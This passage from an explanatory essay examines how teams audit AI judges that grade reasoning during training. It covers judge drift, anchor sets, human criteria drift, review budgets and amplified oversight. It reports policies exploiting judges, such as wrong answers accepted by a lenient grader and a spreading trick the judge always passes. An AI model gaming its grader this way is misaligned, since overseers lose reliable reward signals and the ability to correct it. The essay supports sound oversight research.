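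Other judges would have given only a weak warning. Llama and Gemma models, which were not used in the training, also accepted more of the new wrong answers than of the old ones, though the effect was weaker for Llama.

These results come from an extreme setting. Zhou prevented the model from writing out its reasoning, which kept accuracy low and left many wrong answers to exploit. When the model wrote out its reasoning and got 76% to 88% of answers right, the gap between pass rate and accuracy was 9 to 13 points. The judge also graded final answers against an answer key, but reasoning steps have no key, so people have to supply the standard.

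The best remedy Zhou found was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was grading. This cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 72% to 1%. It would be harder to do when grading individual steps, because a proof can have many valid next steps, so a mismatch with the judge's own step is weak evidence that the graded step is wrong.

#### What to audit during training

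People should audit a random sample of the latest policy's work, including both accepted and rejected cases, and record which version of the policy wrote each case. In Zhou's main experiment, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose only from about 72% to 79%, because the judge was accepting more answers of every kind. Over all answers, the judge's disagreement with the answer key rose from about 52% to 75%.

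Recording the type of fault behind each disagreement can reveal drift much earlier than counting total disagreements. Suppose the judge always passes a new trick that appears in 0.1% of steps at round zero and doubles every round, while other disagreements stay at 5%. With 300 checks per round, the total probably won't cross the control limit until round six, when the trick is in 6.4% of steps. But at round three, when it is in 0.8%, the audit has about a 69% chance of containing at least two examples. Reviewers who notice that both have the same unfamiliar fault could report it three rounds earlier.

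### When people change their standard

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of criteria drift, which is that grading can change the graders' own criteria. In the study, nine software practitioners used a tool that builds AI judges from human grades. They needed criteria to grade, but they worked out many of them only as they graded. Even those who started by grading examples kept refining their criteria, and some changed earlier grades.

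The study was small and qualitative, so it doesn't measure how often this happens. It also concerned general AI outputs and people new to the task, whose standards were probably less settled than a mathematician's. But the same thing could easily happen with proofs. A reviewer might accept the phrase "it clearly follows" for weeks, then notice that the policy uses it whenever the argument is hard, and start rejecting it.

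Blind relabelling can detect a change in the human standard. Suppose new reviewers relabel 200 old steps and give 26 of them a different label. Careless mistakes would produce some changes, but if the standard and the reviewers' skill were the same in both rounds, changes from accept to reject should be about as common as changes from reject to accept. If 20 of the 26 go from accept to reject, chance would produce a split at least this uneven less than 1% of the time. A stricter standard is one explanation, but the new reviewers might instead be more attentive, so they should also give their reasons.

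If people want the new standard, the team has to relabel the anchors and revise the judge's instructions together. If the team updated only the judge, the anchor test would show drift even though the judge had moved closer to what people want. If it updated neither, the test would show no drift while the judge trained the policy on a standard that people had abandoned.

### How anchor sets go wrong

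Good results on the anchors become weaker evidence about current work over time, because the labels reflect an old human standard and the cases come from an old policy. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically. Replacing some of them with recent cases from the random audit also helps, but each replacement changes the baseline, so the e-process has to start again.

Anchors can also leak into the judge's training. Developers might tune the judge's prompt on them, or add them to its training examples because good human labels are scarce. Suppose a judge at first gets 90% of both the anchors and other cases right. Developers then tune it on half the anchors, and it memorises their labels, while its accuracy on everything else falls to 80%. It will get all of the memorised half right and 80% of the other half, so its accuracy on the anchors will still be 90%, hiding the drop. A team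 can check for a leak by comparing the judge's accuracy on the regular anchors with its accuracy on a sealed set from the same period that nobody has used for tuning.

An anchor set doesn't contain new kinds of fault that first appear in the policy's outputs after people choose the anchors, so a judge could accept every instance of a new fault and still score perfectly on the set. A change in the judge can also be too narrow to notice. If it affects only geometry, and geometry makes up 5% of a set of 200, only ten anchors can reveal it.

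### Two systems in regular use

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a weekly audit of a judge at Netflix that checks short messages explaining why the service recommended a programme. Each week, at least three people rate each of about 300 messages, and the majority label counts as correct. The sample includes fixed groups of messages that the system served unchanged, served after revision or dropped, with extra weight on new programmes.

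Kong and colleagues compare the judge and each rater with the majority label, and raise an alert if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater. The alert limit is 88% if the raters score 90%, 92% and 94%, but 78% if they score 84%, 90% and 96%. Because the limit depends on the raters' scores, it allows for weeks when the cases are hard for everyone, but one careless rater makes the test less sensitive. A standard deviation based on only a few raters is also very unstable.

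No alert occurred during a five-week trial, so the automatic retraining that an alert should trigger never ran in live use. The trial was also too short to show much about slow drift. Raters who read the messages still found recurring problems that didn't show up in the agreement figures, such as messages that met every criterion but were confusing. When this happened, the team revised the guidelines for both the raters and the judge.

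The team then adds the audited messages to the data used to tune the judge. Each week's sample is still a fair test when people first rate it, but the team can't use those messages later as anchors.

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes Meta's system for grading whole conversations between customers and AI agents that answer for businesses. The judge and a first reviewer label each sampled conversation independently. If they agree, their label is final. If not, a second reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning and decides. More experienced annotators then audit some of the results. This audit is needed to catch errors that the judge and the first reviewer share.

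Luo and Gao track the judge with its net detection rate:

net detection rate = true-positive rate − false-positive rate.

For a judge of steps, the true-positive rate would be the share of faulty steps it rejects, and the false-positive rate the share of sound steps it rejects. A perfect judge has a net detection rate of 1, and a judge that can't tell faulty steps from sound ones has a rate of 0. If 5% of steps are faulty, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 95% of the time but has a net detection rate of 0.

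The measure also shows how much of a real change the judge's figures would reveal. If p is the true share of faulty steps, the share the judge rejects is

false-positive rate + net detection rate × p.

If the judge's net detection rate is 0.55 and its two error rates stay the same, a 10-point fall in the true share of faulty steps appears as a fall of only 5.5 points in the share the judge flags.

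The first audit at Meta found that the judge was no better than chance at identifying conversations that failed because of the agent's own limitations. Reviewers had been using the judge as an aid for more than a year, and the measures of its separate parts looked acceptable.

| Audit | Failures caused by the agent | Failures caused by missing business information |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.02 | 0.30 |
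| Second | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Last reported | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| People working with the judge, last audit | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The judge improved greatly as the team corrected labels, revised guidelines and released new versions. Luo and Gao can't say which of these changes helped most, because the changes happened together and there was no comparison group. They also give no margins of error, which could be wide for steps. If 5% of steps are faulty, a random audit of 300 contains only about 15 faulty ones, so the estimated share of faulty steps that the judge catches has a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points. To track this share weekly, a team would have to draw extra cases from the steps the judge rejects and weight them to correct for the oversampling.

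After the period of improvement, the results levelled off for about ten weeks. Then the reviewers' labels began to match the auditors' labels every time. Luo and Gao concluded that the reviewers' accuracy had become impossible to measure, rather than perfect. A control chart should therefore have a lower limit too. In the earlier example, with 300 checks and a usual disagreement rate of 5%, three or fewer disagreements in a week would be as suspicious as 27. The team should then check whether its reviewers can see the judge's grades.

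## How much human effort keeps the audit meaningful?

At Meta, reviewers kept labelling conversations after the labels had stopped showing how accurate the reviewers were, so an audit can take hundreds of hours without measuring anything. Kim knew of very little guidance on how much human oversight to keep when validating benchmarks.

Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, argues that human review can exist in name only. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies and identifies two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies ask of them. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms easier to adopt, because an agency can point to the person who signs off on the decisions. A ban on "solely" automated decisions, for example, still allows a decision that someone has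 rubber-stamped. Green argues that requiring "meaningful" review doesn't fix this, because training doesn't reliably teach people to catch an algorithm's mistakes.

In Green's cases, a government official usually sees the algorithm's recommendation before deciding, whereas an auditor can grade a solution without seeing the AI judge's verdict. Blind grading removes the temptation to defer to the judge, but it doesn't make a proof easier to follow or give the reviewer more time. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him saying that overseers "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

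Green argues that before agencies use an algorithm, they should have to produce evidence that their human oversight works and get public approval. A team that trains a model on an AI judge's grades could at least produce such evidence for its own oversight.

### Five tests of an audit

An audit is meaningful if it passes these five tests:

- It can detect a change that matters, in time to act on it.
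- It reaches every kind of case.
- Reviewers reach their verdicts independently of the AI judge.
- Reviewers are able to judge the cases.
- A bad result has consequences.

A team can tell whether its audit would detect an important change only if it decides in advance how large a change matters and how soon it needs to know. A team that checks 50 solutions a week during a two-week run would probably miss even a doubling of the disagreement rate, so it could honestly report "no significant change" every week almost regardless of what happened to the judge.

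An audit needs to cover every kind of case, but practical details often create gaps that are easy to overlook. Suppose the review software can't display diagrams, so reviewers skip geometry, which makes up 5% of solutions. If the judge misgrades 40% of geometry and 1% of everything else, its true error rate is about 3%, but the audit's estimate will be about 1%. Including geometry in the random sample fixes the estimate, but doesn't guarantee much information about rare types. If a team checks 300 random solutions a week, a type that makes up 0.5% of solutions will be missing from the sample in about 22% of weeks, so a team that cares about such a type has to sample it more heavily.

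Keeping reviewers independent takes more than hiding the judge's grade from them. A reviewer who is stuck on a proof might paste it into a chatbot built on the same model as the judge. The audit would then partly measure how often the model agrees with itself, which could make the judge look more accurate than it is. A bonus for agreeing with the judge would distort the results in a similar way. The team has to forbid both, and it should give reviewers a separate "I can't tell" option for work they can't assess.

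Ability matters more than it might seem, because weak reviewers waste most of their own work. An appendix by Choi and colleagues shows how to correct for reviewers' mistakes when estimating what share of a model's answers are right. The correction needs two rates: the share of sound answers that reviewers accept, s, and the share of faulty ones they accept, a. If reviewers accept a share r of everything they read, then

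true share of sound answers = (r − a)/(s − a).

Dividing by s − a magnifies the sampling noise. Suppose 80% of solutions are sound, and reviewers accept 80% of the sound ones (s = 0.8) and 60% of the faulty ones (a = 0.6). They would need to read about 28 times as many solutions as perfect reviewers to reach the same precision, so 300 of their reviews give roughly the precision of ten perfect ones. The team also has to estimate s and a from solutions already known to be sound or faulty. If it uses 100 of each, the standard error of the estimated share of sound solutions can't fall below about 17 percentage points, however many solutions the reviewers then read. An audit of research proofs by people with only school mathematics might look thorough and still be too imprecise to be useful.

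Finally, someone has to act on the result. The audit achieves nothing if a team finds that the error rate has tripled and carries on training. People can't regrade a whole batch of 200,000 solutions, which would take 40,000 hours at 12 minutes each. In practice, the team would retrain the judge, have the new version regrade the batch, and restart training from a point before the errors spread. If it can't repair the judge quickly, it should halt the run. It is best to set the limit that triggers each step, and name the person who can stop the run, before anyone has seen a bad result. The control limit described earlier would give a false alarm in about 0.3% of normal weeks, or roughly once in six years, so the risk of one doesn't justify ignoring the limit.

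### A weekly budget

Suppose a judge grades 200,000 solutions a week (64 attempts at each of 3,125 problems) and a human review takes 12 minutes on average. Twelve minutes is about twice as long as Yang and colleagues measured when people labelled proofs for ProofVerifier, but it gives the reviewer time to write down the fault.

| Work | Reviews per week | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits of solutions the judge didn't escalate | 300 | 60 |
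| Escalated solutions (0.5%) | 1,000 | 200 |
| Second reviews | 60 | 12 |
| Relabelling anchors (200 every 16 weeks) | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 1,372.5 | 274.5 |

The total is about 275 hours, or eight reviewers working 35 hours each. They would read 1,300 of the week's solutions, or 0.65%. Sixty of those would get a second review. These are the 20 or so random cases where the reviewer and the judge disagree, plus about 40 where they agree.

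Eight reviewers is probably too few, because that figure assumes each one reads proofs attentively for seven hours a day. If they can manage only four hours, the team needs 14 reviewers. If the team instead cut the time per review, it would complete the same number of reviews but miss more faults, which is the kind of nominal oversight Green describes.

The next table gives the total hours per week for different escalation rates and review times, with the other work unchanged.

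| Solutions escalated | 6 minutes per review | 12 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 57 | 115 | 573 |
| 0.5% | 137 | 275 | 1,373 |
| 2% | 437 | 875 | 4,373 |
| 10% | 2,037 | 4,075 | 20,373 |

Doubling the review time per solution doubles the total workload, while doubling the escalation rate from 0.5% to 1% raises it by 73%. But the escalation rate can vary far more. In tests by Jung and colleagues, which used summaries rather than reasoning, the judges left 44% of cases undecided when the target was 90% agreement with people. The same rate here would mean 88,000 escalated solutions a week and about 500 reviewers. The 0.5% rate is therefore a limit set by reviewer capacity, and the judge will leave many more solutions undecided than reviewers can read.

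The random audit takes less time than escalation and, as explained earlier, doesn't need to grow with the batch. If the judge graded two million solutions a week, escalating 0.5% of them would take 2,000 hours, but the random audit would still take 60. So a team that has to save money should cut escalation before random audits. At the current volume, lowering the escalation rate to 0.2% saves 120 hours a week, twice as much as dropping the random audit, and the team can still measure how well the judge performs.

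Escalation may also be worth less in training than elsewhere. If 30% of escalated grades are wrong, reviewers correct 300 grades in the 200 hours, or one per 40 minutes of reading. Correcting one reward out of 200,000 is rarely worth 40 minutes of a mathematician's time. Most of the benefit probably comes from retraining the judge on the corrected cases, and a few hundred varied examples a week might be enough for that. Where people act directly on a verdict, as with a safety proof, each correction can easily justify the time it takes.

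When there isn't much to grade, the team can skip the AI judge and grade everything by hand. Arawjo recommends mixing human and AI grades only if the full set is too large or costly to grade by hand and people agree substantially on what they are grading. Five hundred solutions would take 100 hours at 12 minutes each, so a team with eight reviewers could read them all.

### Direct audits or a second judge?

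A team could also use its human labels to calibrate a second AI judge, then have that judge grade everything. Choi and colleagues compared this with a direct audit, in which people check a random sample. Both methods estimate how often a model's answers are right.

The second judge's raw pass rate is misleading, so people measure the share of right answers it accepts, s, and the share of wrong answers it accepts, a. They can then correct for the judge's mistakes with the same formula used above for human mistakes. For example, if s is 95%, a is 40%, and the judge accepts 84% of all answers, then the true share of right answers is (0.84 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40) = 80%.

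Whether this saves human labels depends mostly on the gap between s and a. Let θ be the true share of right answers. For the same precision, and with unlimited judging, the number of labels needed to calibrate the judge, divided by the number needed for a direct audit, is

[θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(a(1 − a))]² / [θ(1 − θ)(s − a)²].

The table applies this formula to judges that each accept 95% of right answers, assuming 80% of all answers are right. The last column uses Kim's formula for combining the judge's grades with a random sample graded by humans.

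| Wrong answers the judge accepts | Judge's accuracy | Labels for a direct audit | Labels to calibrate the judge | Labels for a direct audit that also uses the judge's grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 88% | 100 | 153 | 64 |
| 20% | 92% | 100 | 72 | 44 |
| 10% | 94% | 100 | 48 | 33 |

Calibrating a judge that is 88% accurate takes more human work than ignoring it. The calibration figures also understate the work, because they assume that people already have the right mix of correct and incorrect answers to test the judge on. In practice, reviewers have to read many answers to find enough wrong ones. If only 5% of solutions are faulty, finding 50 faulty ones takes about 1,000 reviews.

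Choi and colleagues had eight models check one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, in 56 pairings on the text benchmark MMLU-Pro. Calibrating the judge took fewer labels than a direct audit in only six pairings. The best result came from GPT-5.5 checking the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, where a direct audit took 1.45 times as many labels as calibration. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it checked GPT-5.5, yet calibrating it took four times as many labels as a direct audit. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images, calibration never reduced the number of labels needed.

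The judge's running costs narrow the case further. Let A be the variance that each human label contributes to the estimate, D the variance that each judge call contributes, and c_H and c_L the costs of one human label and one judge call. The variances shrink to A/B and D/M with B labels and M calls, and Choi and colleagues find the cheapest combination of the two. It costs less than a direct audit only if

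(√A + √(D × c_L/c_H))² < θ(1 − θ).

For the best judge in the table above, A is 0.076 and D is 0.238, so using it saves money only if a human label costs at least 15 times as much as a judge call. The required precision cancels out, so a more exact estimate raises the cost of both options without changing which is cheaper. If A exceeds θ(1 − θ), using the second judge costs more than relying only on human labels, even if its calls are free.

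In the six favourable pairings, the second judge would save money only if a human label cost more than about $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 and $21.55 respectively. A 12-minute review at $60 an hour costs $12, so the second judge would save money in five of the 56 pairings. For expert reviewers, computing costs usually matter less than whether the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones.

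A direct random audit is therefore the safer default, and the team can still use an AI judge's grades to make the estimate more precise. The savings in the table's last column apply to estimates of the policy's score. They are usually much smaller for estimates of the judge's own error rate.

### When the reasoning outgrows the reviewers

Everything described so far depends on reviewers who can tell a sound step from a faulty one, and fewer people can do this as the policy improves. Jain and colleagues use the term "amplified oversight" for the search for ways to keep human evaluation meaningful. There are three main options for an audit.

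Reviewers could check a judge's specific objection instead of the whole argument. If reading a research proof takes three hours and checking one objection takes ten minutes, an expert with 30 hours can read ten proofs or check 180 objections. Nie and colleagues found that models are better at checking a specific objection than a whole argument, and people plausibly are too. But a judge raises no objection to a fault it has missed, so checking its objections can reveal false fails but not false passes. Finding false passes requires objections from another source, such as a second model rewarded for each fault that people confirm. Some full readings are still necessary to find faults that no model reports.

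Another option is to use fewer but more expert reviewers. Suppose the 60 hours for random audits could cover either 300 twelve-minute reviews by the weak reviewers in the earlier example or 20 three-hour reviews by specialists who rarely err. The 300 reviews would provide roughly as much information as ten perfect ones, and the specialists' reviews would provide about twice that. But even if the specialists found no wrong grades, the judge's error rate could still be as high as 14%. A 60-hour audit can therefore detect a very unreliable judge, but it can't confirm that a judge is reliable.

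The remaining option is to give reviewers AI assistance. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this with more than 420 online workers and GPT-5-mini, on questions about science, facts, long texts and deception. The questions had known answers, so the study didn't test grading reasoning. On 952 questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and a majority vote of unaided people was right 49.9% of the time. Sending people the questions the model was least sure about raised accuracy to 69.3%. That is a gain of about four questions, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from chance.

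On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, it was right 37.7% of the time. Always picking the better of the model's answer and the human majority's would have raised accuracy to 53.3%, more than the method achieved. The model's confidence was too poor a guide to make that choice, and on the deception questions it didn't separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones at all.

One kind of help was to show people the model's two most likely answers. This raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on questions the model had got right, but by only 5 points on questions it had got wrong, and that smaller gain could be due to chance. This fits what Jain and colleagues found with fact-checkers.

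In the other kind, the model split each question into smaller ones and gave people those it was unsure about. This helped with long texts, where accuracy rose by 25 points, but people got none of the deception questions right. When asked whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, the model would write smaller questions about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none about the suspicious behaviour. An assistant that divides a proof into parts could fail in the same way, by asking reviewers to check each calculation but not whether the theorem applies. People should therefore choose at least some of the questions themselves.

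These workers had no special expertise, and GPT-5-mini was well below the best models of its time, so experts might gain either more or less from such help. There is currently no good evidence that AI assistance can keep reviewers useful once they can't follow the policy's reasoning.

### Can people stop labelling?

Some developers have concluded that human labels can be phased out once automatic ones match them, as Shao and colleagues did in the last two rounds of DeepSeekMath-V2. There are good reasons for this. Replacing a good judge's grades with those of less accurate reviewers, as in the earlier example, makes the training data worse. Expert time is also scarce, and time spent labeling routine proofs can't go to improving the rubric or looking for new tricks. Continuing to require human labels could also create the problem Green warns about, where people sign off on work they can't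 assess.

The argument for phasing out human labels in training assumes that the AI judge matches them. A blind random sample can show this only for the policy that wrote the cases, and training then changes the policy. The argument therefore also supports continuing to audit, though this may take only 60 hours a week.

The opposing view is that people remain necessary because the standard for judging reasoning depends on what informed people would accept. If nobody asks them, the judge can only be assessed against an old standard. For example, if people haven't decided how much a proof may leave out, a more accurate judge can't settle the question the way a more accurate calculator can settle an arithmetic dispute.

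This view explains why the team must ask some people, but not how many. A few hundred careful verdicts a month might be enough to keep the standard current. The view is also hard to apply when nobody can follow the reasoning, because people can't give informed endorsement to a step they don't understand. The team could count "I can't tell" as a rejection and reward only solutions that reviewers can follow. This would encourage the policy to explain itself clearly, but also discourage sound arguments that are too hard to explain. Or the team could accept the judge's verdict and admit that, in those cases, it no longer knows whether people would endorse the reasoning.

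Sampura Research, a new nonprofit, is betting that human judgment will keep adding to AI oversight for years. Its founder, Rishub Jain, led the DeepMind study of fact-checkers, and it has about $11 million in grants and pledges. Deccan Chronicle's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026) presents the project as a challenge to companies that use AI to oversee AI. In its first six months, Sampura plans to build better judges of AI conversations and agents' actions, and a leaderboard comparing people, AI systems and combinations of the two. It then wants to study how AI companies could use such judges in training and monitoring. The founders argue that trusted people add a layer of defence whose errors are uncorrelated with the AI's, though they accept that AI alone may turn out to judge best.

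The evidence that human and model errors are uncorrelated is mixed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports that people also struggled with many of the questions the model got wrong, but that the errors overlapped less on two of the deception datasets. People may therefore help more with spotting manipulation than with checking difficult mathematics.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, doubts the value of a general benchmark, pointing out that regulators approve a drug only for a particular illness and dose. By the same reasoning, a judge's overall rank would be a poor guide to how well it grades geometry proofs. Commenters on Sampura's announcement said that the leaderboard would need a lot of human labour, and that reasonable people disagree about some of what it would measure, such as cultural bias. One also argued that better judges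 would speed up progress in AI capabilities as much as in safety.

The hardest objection concerns the standard the judge enforces. Sampura acknowledges that even a perfect judge can enforce a flawed specification, and plans to work on specifications later, using a similar method of steady improvement against a benchmark. A commenter asked what would keep the same flaw out of that benchmark. If the people who label the leaderboard's cases accept any step that gives the right result, the winning judge will also accept invalid steps such as cancelling the sixes.
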